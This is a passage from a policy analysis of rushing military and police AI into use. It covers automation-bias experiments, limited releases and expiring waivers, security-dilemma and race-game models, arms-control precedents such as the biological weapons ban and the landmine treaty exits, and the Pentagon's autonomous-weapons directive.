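When the Home Office published the results, it relied heavily on the fact that trained people check every match. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators didn't know a match is only intelligence, which they must support with other evidence before acting. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on matches and taken inappropriate action, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

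*Automation bias* is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because a machine gave it, is *algorithm aversion*. Officials often argue that having a human in the loop makes an untested system safe enough to field. How far this is true depends on how common the two mistakes are.

Kahn and colleagues measured both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still undergoing tests. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar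 age and education from nine countries.

In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all the trials analysed, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those trials included ones in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as skill at the task, they estimated that cadets followed that advice about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent.

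The study is good news for the Army, but it has limits. The cadets were not under fire, and they had volunteered for a little course credit. They looked at ten aircraft, not hundreds of targets in a shift. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the cadets had had more time to get used to AI. The experiment also didn't measure what happens when a system fails to raise an alarm and its users therefore don't look.

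Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer. But if soldiers ignore a good system nearly half the time, an agency loses much of the speed it gained by skipping tests. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. In their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew rejected the output.

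The cadets did respond to claims about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still undergoing tests. The difference between AI and human advice was negligible. It is sensible to trust a tested adviser more, but the researchers had assigned these descriptions at random, so they were not evidence of actual testing. An agency that waived most of a system's tests and then told its soldiers it had passed would be encouraging the same trust without having earned it.

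### Whether field use is the best test

Defenders of fast release reply that real use is the best test. Hegseth's memo to the Department of War calls for "continuous field experimentation", in which operators get new AI early, report back "within days not years", and receive improvements faster than the enemy can adapt. No test range reproduces a determined enemy, bad weather and exhausted users at once. Ukraine's drone makers learn things in a week at the front that they couldn't learn in a year of trials.

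The argument holds for systems whose failures are visible, small and quick to repair. If a drone loses its way when the enemy jams it, the pilot knows at once, the loss is a few hundred dollars, and the maker can change the software that week. Such feedback makes *L* small in the rule, because the first failure leads to a repair.

The case for testing less is much weaker when failures are hard to see. If software mistakes a family's house for a command post and a missile destroys it, the strike is recorded as a success unless somebody investigates. British police forces ran hundreds of thousands of face searches over about a decade, and it took laboratory tests to establish the size of the bias. Officers see one search at a time, so when an innocent person answers a few questions and goes home, it doesn't look to them like part of a pattern.

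Reports from the field also help only if someone believes them. Submarine crews gave the Mark 14 torpedo realistic testing by firing it at Japanese ships in combat, but its designers blamed the crews for its failures for a year and a half. The designers were persuaded only after Lockwood and others turned the complaints into measurements.

Field use can still supply large numbers of cases, which a laboratory can't. If a unit checks 300 of a system's recommendations and finds no error, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, because a system with a 1 per cent error rate would get through 300 checks without a mistake only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, the unit needs about 3,000 checks without an error. But it has to check the recommendations against the truth, and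 the result applies only to conditions like the ones it has seen, so it can quickly become out of date if an enemy changes tactics.

### Limited release and waivers that expire

Agencies have options between full testing and none. The simplest is a *limited release*, in which some units get the system while others wait for the test results. It works best if the agency chooses the first units carefully. In the earlier example, with *d* at 5, fielding at once has an expected loss of 20, and testing first has one of 23 (15 from the delay and 8 from faults that testing misses). If a tenth of the units face half the danger that the system would counter, and only those units receive the system during the three months of tests, the loss from delay falls to 7.5. The faults that the tests will catch add about 1.2 in those units, and the missed faults still add 8. The total is about 16.7, which is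 lower than the expected loss from either alternative.

If the agency had picked a tenth of its units at random, the total would have been 22.7, worse than fielding everywhere. A pilot scheme at a convenient base near headquarters may therefore achieve very little. The right places for a pilot are where the need is greatest or where a mistake would do least harm.

*Testing during use* means that the agency keeps measuring after release. The Pentagon has adopted a version of this for its software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. It requires the department's components to determine what risks each AI tool poses, verify before deployment that the tool performs well enough, and monitor its performance continuously in operation. A person must approve any change AI makes to code on which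 safety or security depends, and developers must record which models they used. These rules are sensible, and the department adopted them eight months after Hegseth had listed testing among the blockers. An overseer should ask whether Hegseth's board can waive them, since they are department policy.

A waiver that expires lets an official move quickly but forces somebody to review the decision later. Without an end date, an emergency exception tends to become the normal procedure, because nobody has to defend it again. Trump's one-year limit on exceptions for suppliers would be a reasonable model, though a year is a long time for a system that chooses targets.

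Before release, when nobody has a success to protect, the agency should write down its *stop conditions*, the results that will lead it to suspend the system. In 2024 the British police raised their threshold and only then discovered how many leads they would lose. They changed their minds within weeks, under pressure from the forces that wanted the leads. If they had agreed beforehand how much bias they would tolerate, and how many lost leads they would accept to avoid it, they would have found it harder to give way.

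A police force can suspend an AI system while it looks into a problem and still go on policing. Essex Police, for example, paused its live facial recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). In May, Essex Police (2026) published the findings of two studies it had used to set its threshold.

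A waiver for software that proposes targets might combine all of this. It would specify the model version and the units that may use it, and lapse after 90 days or when the supplier changes the model. Officers outside those units would check a random sample of the proposals against other intelligence, including proposals the staff rejected. If more than an agreed share were wrong, the units would stop using the software until an independent tester found the cause. Autonomous weapons would still need any approval the rules require from senior officials. The official who signs the waiver should also record the values of *d* and *L* that justified it, so that somebody can compare them with what happened after 90 days.

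## Estimating how rivals will respond

A system can pass every test and still leave a country less safe, because a rival may respond by fielding something worse. Under the balance premise, an official has to count that response against adopting the system. Officials who make the adversary claim seldom mention it, although their argument implies it. If they think Chinese AI is a reason for the United States to hurry, they should presumably expect American AI to have the same effect on China.

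### When a defensive step alarms others

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explained how states that only want to keep what they have can still threaten one another. Britain before the First World War needed a navy strong enough to protect its shipping. A navy that strong could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, so it threatened them whatever Britain intended.

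The security dilemma is severe when attacking is easier than defending. Jervis suggested asking how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If the answer is 50 cents and one side adds $100 million, the other adds $50 million, the first responds with $25 million, and so on until the increases total about $200 million. If the answer is $1.20, each response is larger than the last, so spending never settles.

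It also matters whether other states can tell defensive equipment from offensive equipment. If they can, a state that only wants protection can buy defensive equipment without frightening them. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and states can't tell the two apart. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this because its leaders believed attack had a big advantage. In the war, trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage, so even a mistaken belief can make the dilemma severe.

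Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A jammer on the roof of a barracks is plainly defensive, but software that picks out tanks in drone video is equally useful for repelling an invasion and for launching one. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show what software a drone is running or whether last night's update lets the drone choose its own targets.

Whether AI favours attack is "genuinely unsettled", according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which points out that cheap drones and dense sensor coverage have caused ruinous losses in massed armoured attacks in Ukraine. The American campaign against Iran suggests that AI favours attack when the attacker's air force already controls the sky, since faster targeting let American forces strike more places per day.

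Jervis added that states can wait if they would survive being cheated. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could worry less about trouble on the Continent because it was an island, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, had to react early. Americans who opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb similarly argued that their country would be safe even if the Soviets got ahead for a time. An official who says there is no time to wait is therefore implying that the country is vulnerable, and should be able to explain where.

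The theory applies best to states that are content with what they have. A government that wants its neighbour's territory won't give up that aim just because the neighbour has shown that it means no harm. According to Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Jervis later argued that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War.

### Three games with different answers

In 1903 a British army memo compared the options for building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built one alone, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If Russia built one alone, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would have spent a lot of money for nothing. The memo concluded that Britain should build. Jervis noticed that it never mentioned the possibility of neither country building a railway.

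The table includes a possibility that officials who make the adversary claim often leave out. "Rushing" means fielding a system fast and with few limits. The numbers show how good each outcome is for one's own side, and the same numbers apply to the rival.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one's own side rushes | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 | 3 |
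| Both rush | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the rival rushes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The *prisoner's dilemma* is named after two prisoners who each gain by informing on the other. In the version for AI adoption, rushing earns a side 4 points instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival rushes too. Rushing is better in both cases, so whether the rival already has the technology doesn't change the decision. Hegseth's "speed wins" and the British defence chief's argument that the faster adopter will win both have this form, so an official who believes them doesn't need to prove anything about China.

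Both sides would still prefer 3 points each a round to 1 each, and they can get 3 if they expect to meet again. Suppose that after every round there is a 50 per cent chance of another, so that each side expects two rounds in all. If each side holds back for as long as the other does, each expects 6 points. A side that rushes in the first round gets 4 points but then expects only 1 more, for a total of 5, because its rival will rush from then on. When the rounds repeat, a rival's past actions matter a good deal, but each side has to be able to see them.

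In the *stag hunt*, a story from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a rabbit alone. Similarly, a country would hold back if it were sure its rival would too. Suppose holding back is worth 4 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it rushes, while rushing is worth 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if it rushes. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and rushing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* exceeds 2/3.

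In this game the adversary claim can determine the right choice, so its reliability is crucial. Suppose a legislator thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival is holding back, and an agency then announces that the rival is rushing. If the agency would say this 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 60 per cent of the time when it was false, then by Bayes' rule the chance that the rival is holding back falls only to about 73 per cent, and the legislator should still hold back. If the agency would say it only 10 per cent of the time when it was false, the chance would fall to about 31 per cent, and the legislator should agree to rush.

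A country can also make holding back less risky by investing in countermeasures and spare equipment. If these raise the value of the worst outcome from 0 to 1, holding back becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds 1/2. Such spending therefore gives the country more time to find out whether its rival has AI.

*Chicken* is named after two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Suppose two countries are each considering software that launches strikes without human approval. If both field it, a false alarm on one side could set off the other side's software before anyone can intervene. Because that is the worst outcome, a country that knows its rival is rushing gets 1 point for holding back and 0 for rushing too, so the adversary claim becomes a reason against adoption. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* seems to treat the race to superintelligence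 as a game of Chicken or something worse, since it concludes that China and the United States both have a vital interest in averting that race.

A driver can win at chicken by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, because the other driver then has to swerve or crash. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* describes a similar strategy that Michael Horowitz imagined for the Cuban missile crisis. American ships would fire automatically at any Soviet ship that broke the blockade, and if Moscow knew this, it would have to choose between war and peace. But the Soviets might have thought the threat was a bluff, and the software might have fired by mistake. Holding back can also fail if a rival's rush to adopt AI is enough to cause a disaster by itself.

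You can usually tell which game an official has in mind by asking two questions. If you were certain the rival would hold back, would you still want to rush? If you were certain the rival was rushing, would joining in make the country safer? An official who answers yes to both is describing a prisoner's dilemma and can drop the adversary claim. One who answers no and then yes is describing a stag hunt, and needs good evidence for the claim. One who answers yes and then no is describing chicken. In Gallup's survey, some Americans supported autonomous weapons only when told to suppose that other countries had them first, and some of these respondents were apparently thinking of a stag hunt.

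### Whether it helps to know how close the rival is

More detailed models let each side choose how cautious to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and some maximum, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

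Building a successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, so if enmity is 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, maximum skill 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum skill 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
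| Only their own skill | 33% | 56% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead doesn't know what it would gain by cutting corners. When teams know only their own skill, weak teams cut corners, but a weak team wins only if the others are weak too. When everyone's skill is public, the leader cuts corners if a rival is close behind. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge in the first column but less dangerous in the second, where the teams dislike each other less and skill matters less.

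The number of teams also matters. The figure at the top of the first column rises from 0 per cent with two teams to 60 per cent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If their scores are *a* and *b*, the first state wins with probability

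exp(*m* × *a*) / [exp(*m* × *a*) + exp(*m* × *b*)].

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, and 77 per cent when *m* is 6. Races with a higher *m* are generally more dangerous, because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by more.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that under public knowledge, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut back sharply on safety. In the example they plotted, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge until *m* reached about 6, and more dangerous above that.

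They illustrate this with three historical examples. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik when it and the United States were close in capability, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off an arms race. In the 1950s Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up. He did not publicly demonstrate the missiles he claimed to have, and the Americans built more of their own.

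The missile case fits the model less well than it seems, because the Americans kept building after they learned in 1961 that they were far ahead. Information doesn't reduce competition if the people running a programme have other reasons to continue.

Both models also assume that a disaster hurts everyone equally. Many faults in military AI mainly hurt the side that owns the system, as the Patriot's did, so states have more reason for caution than the models assume. But both sides in an AI competition field their systems, so both can cause accidents. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this reduces safety, because each side bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. In their model, when enmity is 0.9 and states know neither side's capability, they choose up to 45 per cent less safety if both sides' precautions count equally than if only the winner's count.

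*Safety Not Guaranteed* models a leader and a laggard. It finds that the laggard won't use a risky technology before catching up if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable, but may gamble on using it if it is both capable and very hostile. An American official who thinks the rival is far behind should therefore want the rival to think so too, while one who thinks the race is close has a reason to talk about the race less. Officials who want a bigger budget tend to announce that the race is close, and that message is the most likely to make both sides careless.

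### Is there an AI arms race?

People disagree about whether there is an AI arms race partly because they mean different things by "race". In 2018 Michael Griffin, then a senior Pentagon official, said that there might be an AI arms race "but we're not yet in it". Two years later the Air Force's acquisition chief warned of a "digital arms race with China". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) quotes both and calls the term a catchphrase shared by supporters and opponents of military AI.

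The case against a race is strongest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. China's newest five-year plan says only that it will "explore" ways to develop AGI. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder also funded some of the research groups the article criticises, which makes the criticism more credible.

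But a country can be uninterested in AGI and still compete hard in military AI. Qi (2026), writing from Peking University in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, says that China and the United States both see AI as a key factor in the future military balance. Wang and colleagues describe the PLA's most ambitious goal as matching or exceeding the US military by mid-century. That is a serious ambition, but a goal set for mid-century hardly supports a 30-day deadline.

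A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes "two barely controlled AI races", one between the two superpowers and one between about five companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an argument that the race to AGI is mostly between American companies. If so, slowing China down would leave most of the competitors still racing.

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that no one can win, because the competition has no finish line and leads disappear as knowledge leaks. For example, OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, revealing little about how it worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. In terms of the model with luck, they think *m* is low. They admit that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades. They also accept that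 an AI able to improve itself might give its owner a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let others catch up. Their case depends heavily on that forecast, because *m* could be very high if it is wrong.

The balance premise depends less on whether "race" is the right word than on whether each side's steps cause the other's. Officials on both sides say they do. In March 2026 a journalist asked China's Foreign Ministry about reported Pentagon plans to use AI to find weaknesses in China's power grids. Someone familiar with the Pentagon's thinking had called the plans "a response to what's coming out of China". The ministry's spokesperson replied that the United States had been attacking Chinese infrastructure since before AI, and that China would protect itself "with all measures necessary" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on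 the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

Eight days later China's defence ministry responded to reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of companies' AI. China Daily (2026) reported that the ministry's spokesperson called for human control of all such weapons. According to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, the spokesperson also opposed using a lead in AI to seek "absolute military dominance". In April *PLA Daily* called for the PLA to learn from the war against Iran and move faster, as Liu reported. So within two months, Chinese official sources cited American military AI as a reason for both restraint and speed.

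A government's claim that it is responding to a rival is weak evidence, because it may be blaming the rival for something it wanted to do anyway. A changed production schedule is better evidence. *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*, in The New York Times, reports that after China displayed new drones, US officials pressed American manufacturers, and the arms company Anduril began production three months early. The reaction was real but small, since it changed when the company started production rather than what it built.

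Talk of a race may also weaken people in the rival country who favour caution. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. This is a single remark that an American researcher passed on to Transformer. But American assessments rarely consider this effect, and diplomats could easily ask other Chinese experts whether they have had the same experience.

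By contrast, the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argues that China has a record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, so rules on AI would mostly constrain the United States (NIPP, 2026). This would be a strong argument in the stag hunt because it lowers *p*, but in chicken a low *p* is a reason to hold back. China's record on trade is also only a rough guide to how it would treat rules on weapons that could endanger its own forces.

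*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* concludes that the spread of military AI and arms-race dynamics will probably intensify, but that any resulting increase in the risk of war between great powers is uncertain and possibly modest. This moderate conclusion fits the evidence. The paper also leaves open whether states are racing or simply modernising.

An agency can improve on this for a particular system by writing down its own forecast before fielding the system. It might estimate a 60 per cent chance that China will let its drones select targets without approval within two years if the United States does, and a 40 per cent chance if it doesn't. The estimated effect of the American decision is the difference, 20 percentage points. If the agency gives the same figure in both cases, it believes the American decision won't affect China's, and it should stop describing the system as a way to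 influence China.

### Criminals adapt but don't make deals

Police forces face a simpler problem. In the games, holding back is attractive mainly because the rival might do the same, but criminals won't give up their tools because the police hold back. Jervis observed that someone who puts bars on the windows alarms only criminals, which is the purpose of the bars. The police still have good reasons to limit their own powers, but those reasons concern everyone else's rights and safety, not how criminals will respond.

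A version of the dilemma also arises between police and suspects. Jervis gave the example of an officer in a dark alley who faces a suspect apparently holding a weapon. Each may shoot for fear that the other will. Sending armed robots to routine arrests could give some suspects a new reason to carry guns.

Criminals more often respond by avoiding the tool. British forces usually announce where their live facial recognition vans will be, so a wanted person who sees the announcement can take another street. But adapting is a burden for criminals, and it can create openings for the police. After European police broke into the encrypted phone service EncroChat in 2020, many of its users moved to a competitor, Sky ECC, which police also broke into. Some then moved to a service called ANOM, which the FBI was secretly running. In 2021, the FBI and its partners announced more than 800 arrests from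 the operation.

Crime also does not always move nearby when police concentrate on one place. Braga and colleagues (2019) reviewed 65 studies of extra policing in small high-crime areas and found that the benefits were more likely than the crime to spread to neighbouring streets. That evidence is about patrols, however, and a fraudster can switch software much more easily than a street dealer can move to another corner.

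A police force should therefore estimate how fast a tool will lose its value. Suppose a voice-clone detector prevents £100,000 of fraud in its first month. If it kept working as well, it would prevent £6 million over five years. If fraudsters learned to evade it and it lost a tenth of its remaining effect each month, the total would be just under £1 million. A £2 million contract would be well worth the money in the first case but not in the second.

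The supplier will quote the detector's results from the first month. The force can ask how they changed when new voice-cloning software came out, and can pay by the month instead of signing for five years. It can also favour measures that don't depend on the quality of the fake, such as the call-back rule, which a fraudster could defeat only by taking over the relative's phone line as well.

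## Deciding whether to keep limits the other side ignores

The balance premise also covers what a country loses when it gives up agreed limits. If the opponent already ignores a limit, the loss depends on why the country accepted that limit in the first place. Officials sometimes assume the country loses nothing, because a rule that only one side obeys looks like a handicap, and for some rules they are right.

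An arms control treaty is a bargain in which each side accepts limits because the other does. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. After concluding that Russia had built a forbidden missile, the United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty six months later. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows one side to suspend or end a two-party treaty if the other commits a serious ("material") breach.

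Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception for rules on the "protection of the human person contained in treaties of a humanitarian character". If one army tortures its prisoners, the other still may not torture the prisoners it holds. It owes that restraint to the prisoners, who did not commit the breach. The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

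States have sometimes kept some reciprocity even here. Many of those that joined the 1925 ban on using poison gas reserved the right to reply in kind. Britain still reserves a narrow right to retaliate, after a warning, to make an enemy stop deliberately attacking civilians.

A limit on military AI could be a bargain between rivals or a protection for civilians. A cap on the number of autonomous drones would be a bargain, so if one side cheated, the other would have good reason to reconsider. A rule that a weapon must be able to tell a soldier from a farmer protects the farmer, even if the enemy doesn't follow it. An official who wants to drop a limit because a rival ignores it should therefore first say whom the limit protects.

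A criminal who commits fraud with a cloned voice does not release the police from the rules on data protection and facial recognition, because those rules protect the thousands of other people whose faces and records the police would search. A rise in the harm done by criminals is more relevant, because European human rights law lets the state interfere with privacy where this is necessary and proportionate. A wave of kidnappings could justify a power that a wave of shoplifting could not. But the justification would then be the kidnappings rather than the criminals' use of AI, and the police would have to show that the power helps to solve kidnappings.

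### Giving up biological weapons while a rival expanded

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and keep only defensive research. He did not wait for a treaty or for the Soviet Union to do the same. Over the next few years the Army destroyed its stocks. According to Jonathan Tucker's history, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), officials considered the weapons slow and unreliable, since their effects depended on the weather, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also feared that an American programme would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

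The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that secretly worked on weapons. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and only in 1992 did President Boris Yeltsin admit that the military was responsible.

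Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, recalled in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that American intelligence had fed Moscow false reports of a secret programme, which, if true, means the United States undermined its own example.

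American restraint didn't persuade the Soviet Union to hold back. But the United States gave up little, because Nixon's advisers saw little value in being able to retaliate with biological weapons. Vaccines, masks and detectors might have protected people from Soviet anthrax in a way that American anthrax would not, and Nixon's decision allowed work on all of these defences. The greater danger came from relying on a treaty that nobody could check. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Better intelligence and stronger defences would have reduced that danger, and neither required the United States to make the weapons again.

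The benefits are harder to measure. More than 180 countries have joined the convention, but nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have built biological weapons.

An official who wants to keep a limit on AI can't assume that doing so will bring as little disadvantage as it did in this case. Armies in Ukraine use attack drones every day, and nuclear weapons don't deter a drone strike on a fuel truck. Still, the case shows that a rival's cheating can be large and dangerous without being a good reason to copy it.

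### Leaving the landmine treaty

Five countries that border Russia recently made the opposite choice by leaving the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty.

Their case was strong. Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine, and dense minefields helped it stop the Ukrainian counter-offensive of 2023, so there was little doubt that Russia had the weapon, used it and gained from it. Finland has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, and mines are a cheap way to slow an attacker until troops arrive.

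The governments also had an unusually good reason to hurry. Leaving the treaty takes six months, and a country that is in an armed conflict when the six months end stays bound until the conflict is over. A government that wants to be free of the treaty during a war therefore has to leave before the war starts. Ukraine, which was already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty rather than withdrawing, and several other members objected that the treaty does not allow this.

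The Red Cross and campaigners against landmines replied that mines mostly kill and injure civilians, often years after the fighting ends. According to *Landmine Monitor*, civilians made up 84 per cent of the casualties recorded in 2023 whose status was known. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, warned that weakening the commitment would make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again.

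The five countries also needed to show what the forbidden mines would add, because they already had legal ways to slow an attack. The treaty permits anti-vehicle mines and charges that a soldier sets off by remote control. Supporters could answer that remote-controlled charges need a soldier nearby, and that Russia often attacks in small groups on foot, which anti-vehicle mines do little to stop.

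When the Baltic and Polish defence ministers recommended leaving the mine ban treaty in March 2025, Estonia's minister said that his country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use such mines. Estonia was therefore giving up the limit to gain the option of doing so later and to send a signal. That may have been sensible given the six-month rule, but the benefit was uncertain and the damage to the treaty was immediate.

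Russia can't breach a treaty it never joined, so the five countries could not rely on Article 60. They used the treaty's exit clause, which requires a full explanation. Their parliaments voted to leave, in Finland by 157 to 18, and the governments said they would still obey the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers. Officials who want to drop a limit on AI because of a rival could follow the same procedure, with a public explanation, a vote and a waiting period, but few have offered to.

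### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that weapons are tested realistically against an enemy who adapts. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that it does not ban autonomous weapons, although news reports often suggest that it does. The directive excludes mines, even though a landmine attacks whoever steps on it without any further human decision.

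Some weapons need a further review, in which three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins and three must approve it again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive this review in cases of "urgent military need", but a law for the 2026 financial year requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

Defence officials have said that the United States may be "compelled" to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service. No ban on these weapons exists, so this argument could at most justify a faster review or a waiver. The review seems to have held back very little, since a spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. An official who blames the directive for American delays should be able to name a weapon that it delayed.

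The 2023 revision made the review easier to avoid. For example, it exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend a drone or robotic vehicle by firing at equipment. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, observed that almost any weapon on a drone over enemy territory could count as defending the drone. Breaking Defense noted that a tank counts as equipment even though it has people inside.

The line between permitted and restricted weapons is also vague elsewhere. Under the directive, a weapon counts as only semi-autonomous if an operator chose its "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at such a formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives,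 it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

Some of the most important restraint comes from how armies choose to use a weapon, and an army can drop that restraint overnight. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can apparently carry out a whole attack by themselves, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to strike. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who said in June that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may describe current practice, but the directive allows weapons that select and attack targets with no further human action.

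In his June memorandum, Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year after that. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that the discussion had to include what adversaries are doing. The Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December. By law, it has 30 days to notify the defence committees of any change and explain it, so a committee member can find out whether an unpublished version exists.

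The Pentagon has set firmer dates for its planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November requires the department to propose a commander by 7 January. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing authority if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns the rules for autonomous weapons.

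Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, argued that adversaries are a reason for caution. In a June letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that an accident with an autonomous weapon could lead allies to withdraw access to their bases or airspace. An enemy would therefore have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a system the United States had rushed into use.

Congress may turn part of the directive into law. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the review process a legal requirement (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would collect data on failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

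The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI, but the change would make the limits much harder to drop quickly, because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can't waive a statute. The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion, and in July Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both bills partly as attempts by Congress to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

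### Talks that the largest powers resist

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On 4 September 2026 an expert group adopted its final report, according to a UN transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step towards possible treaty talks, though campaigners accused the United States and Russia of trying to weaken it.

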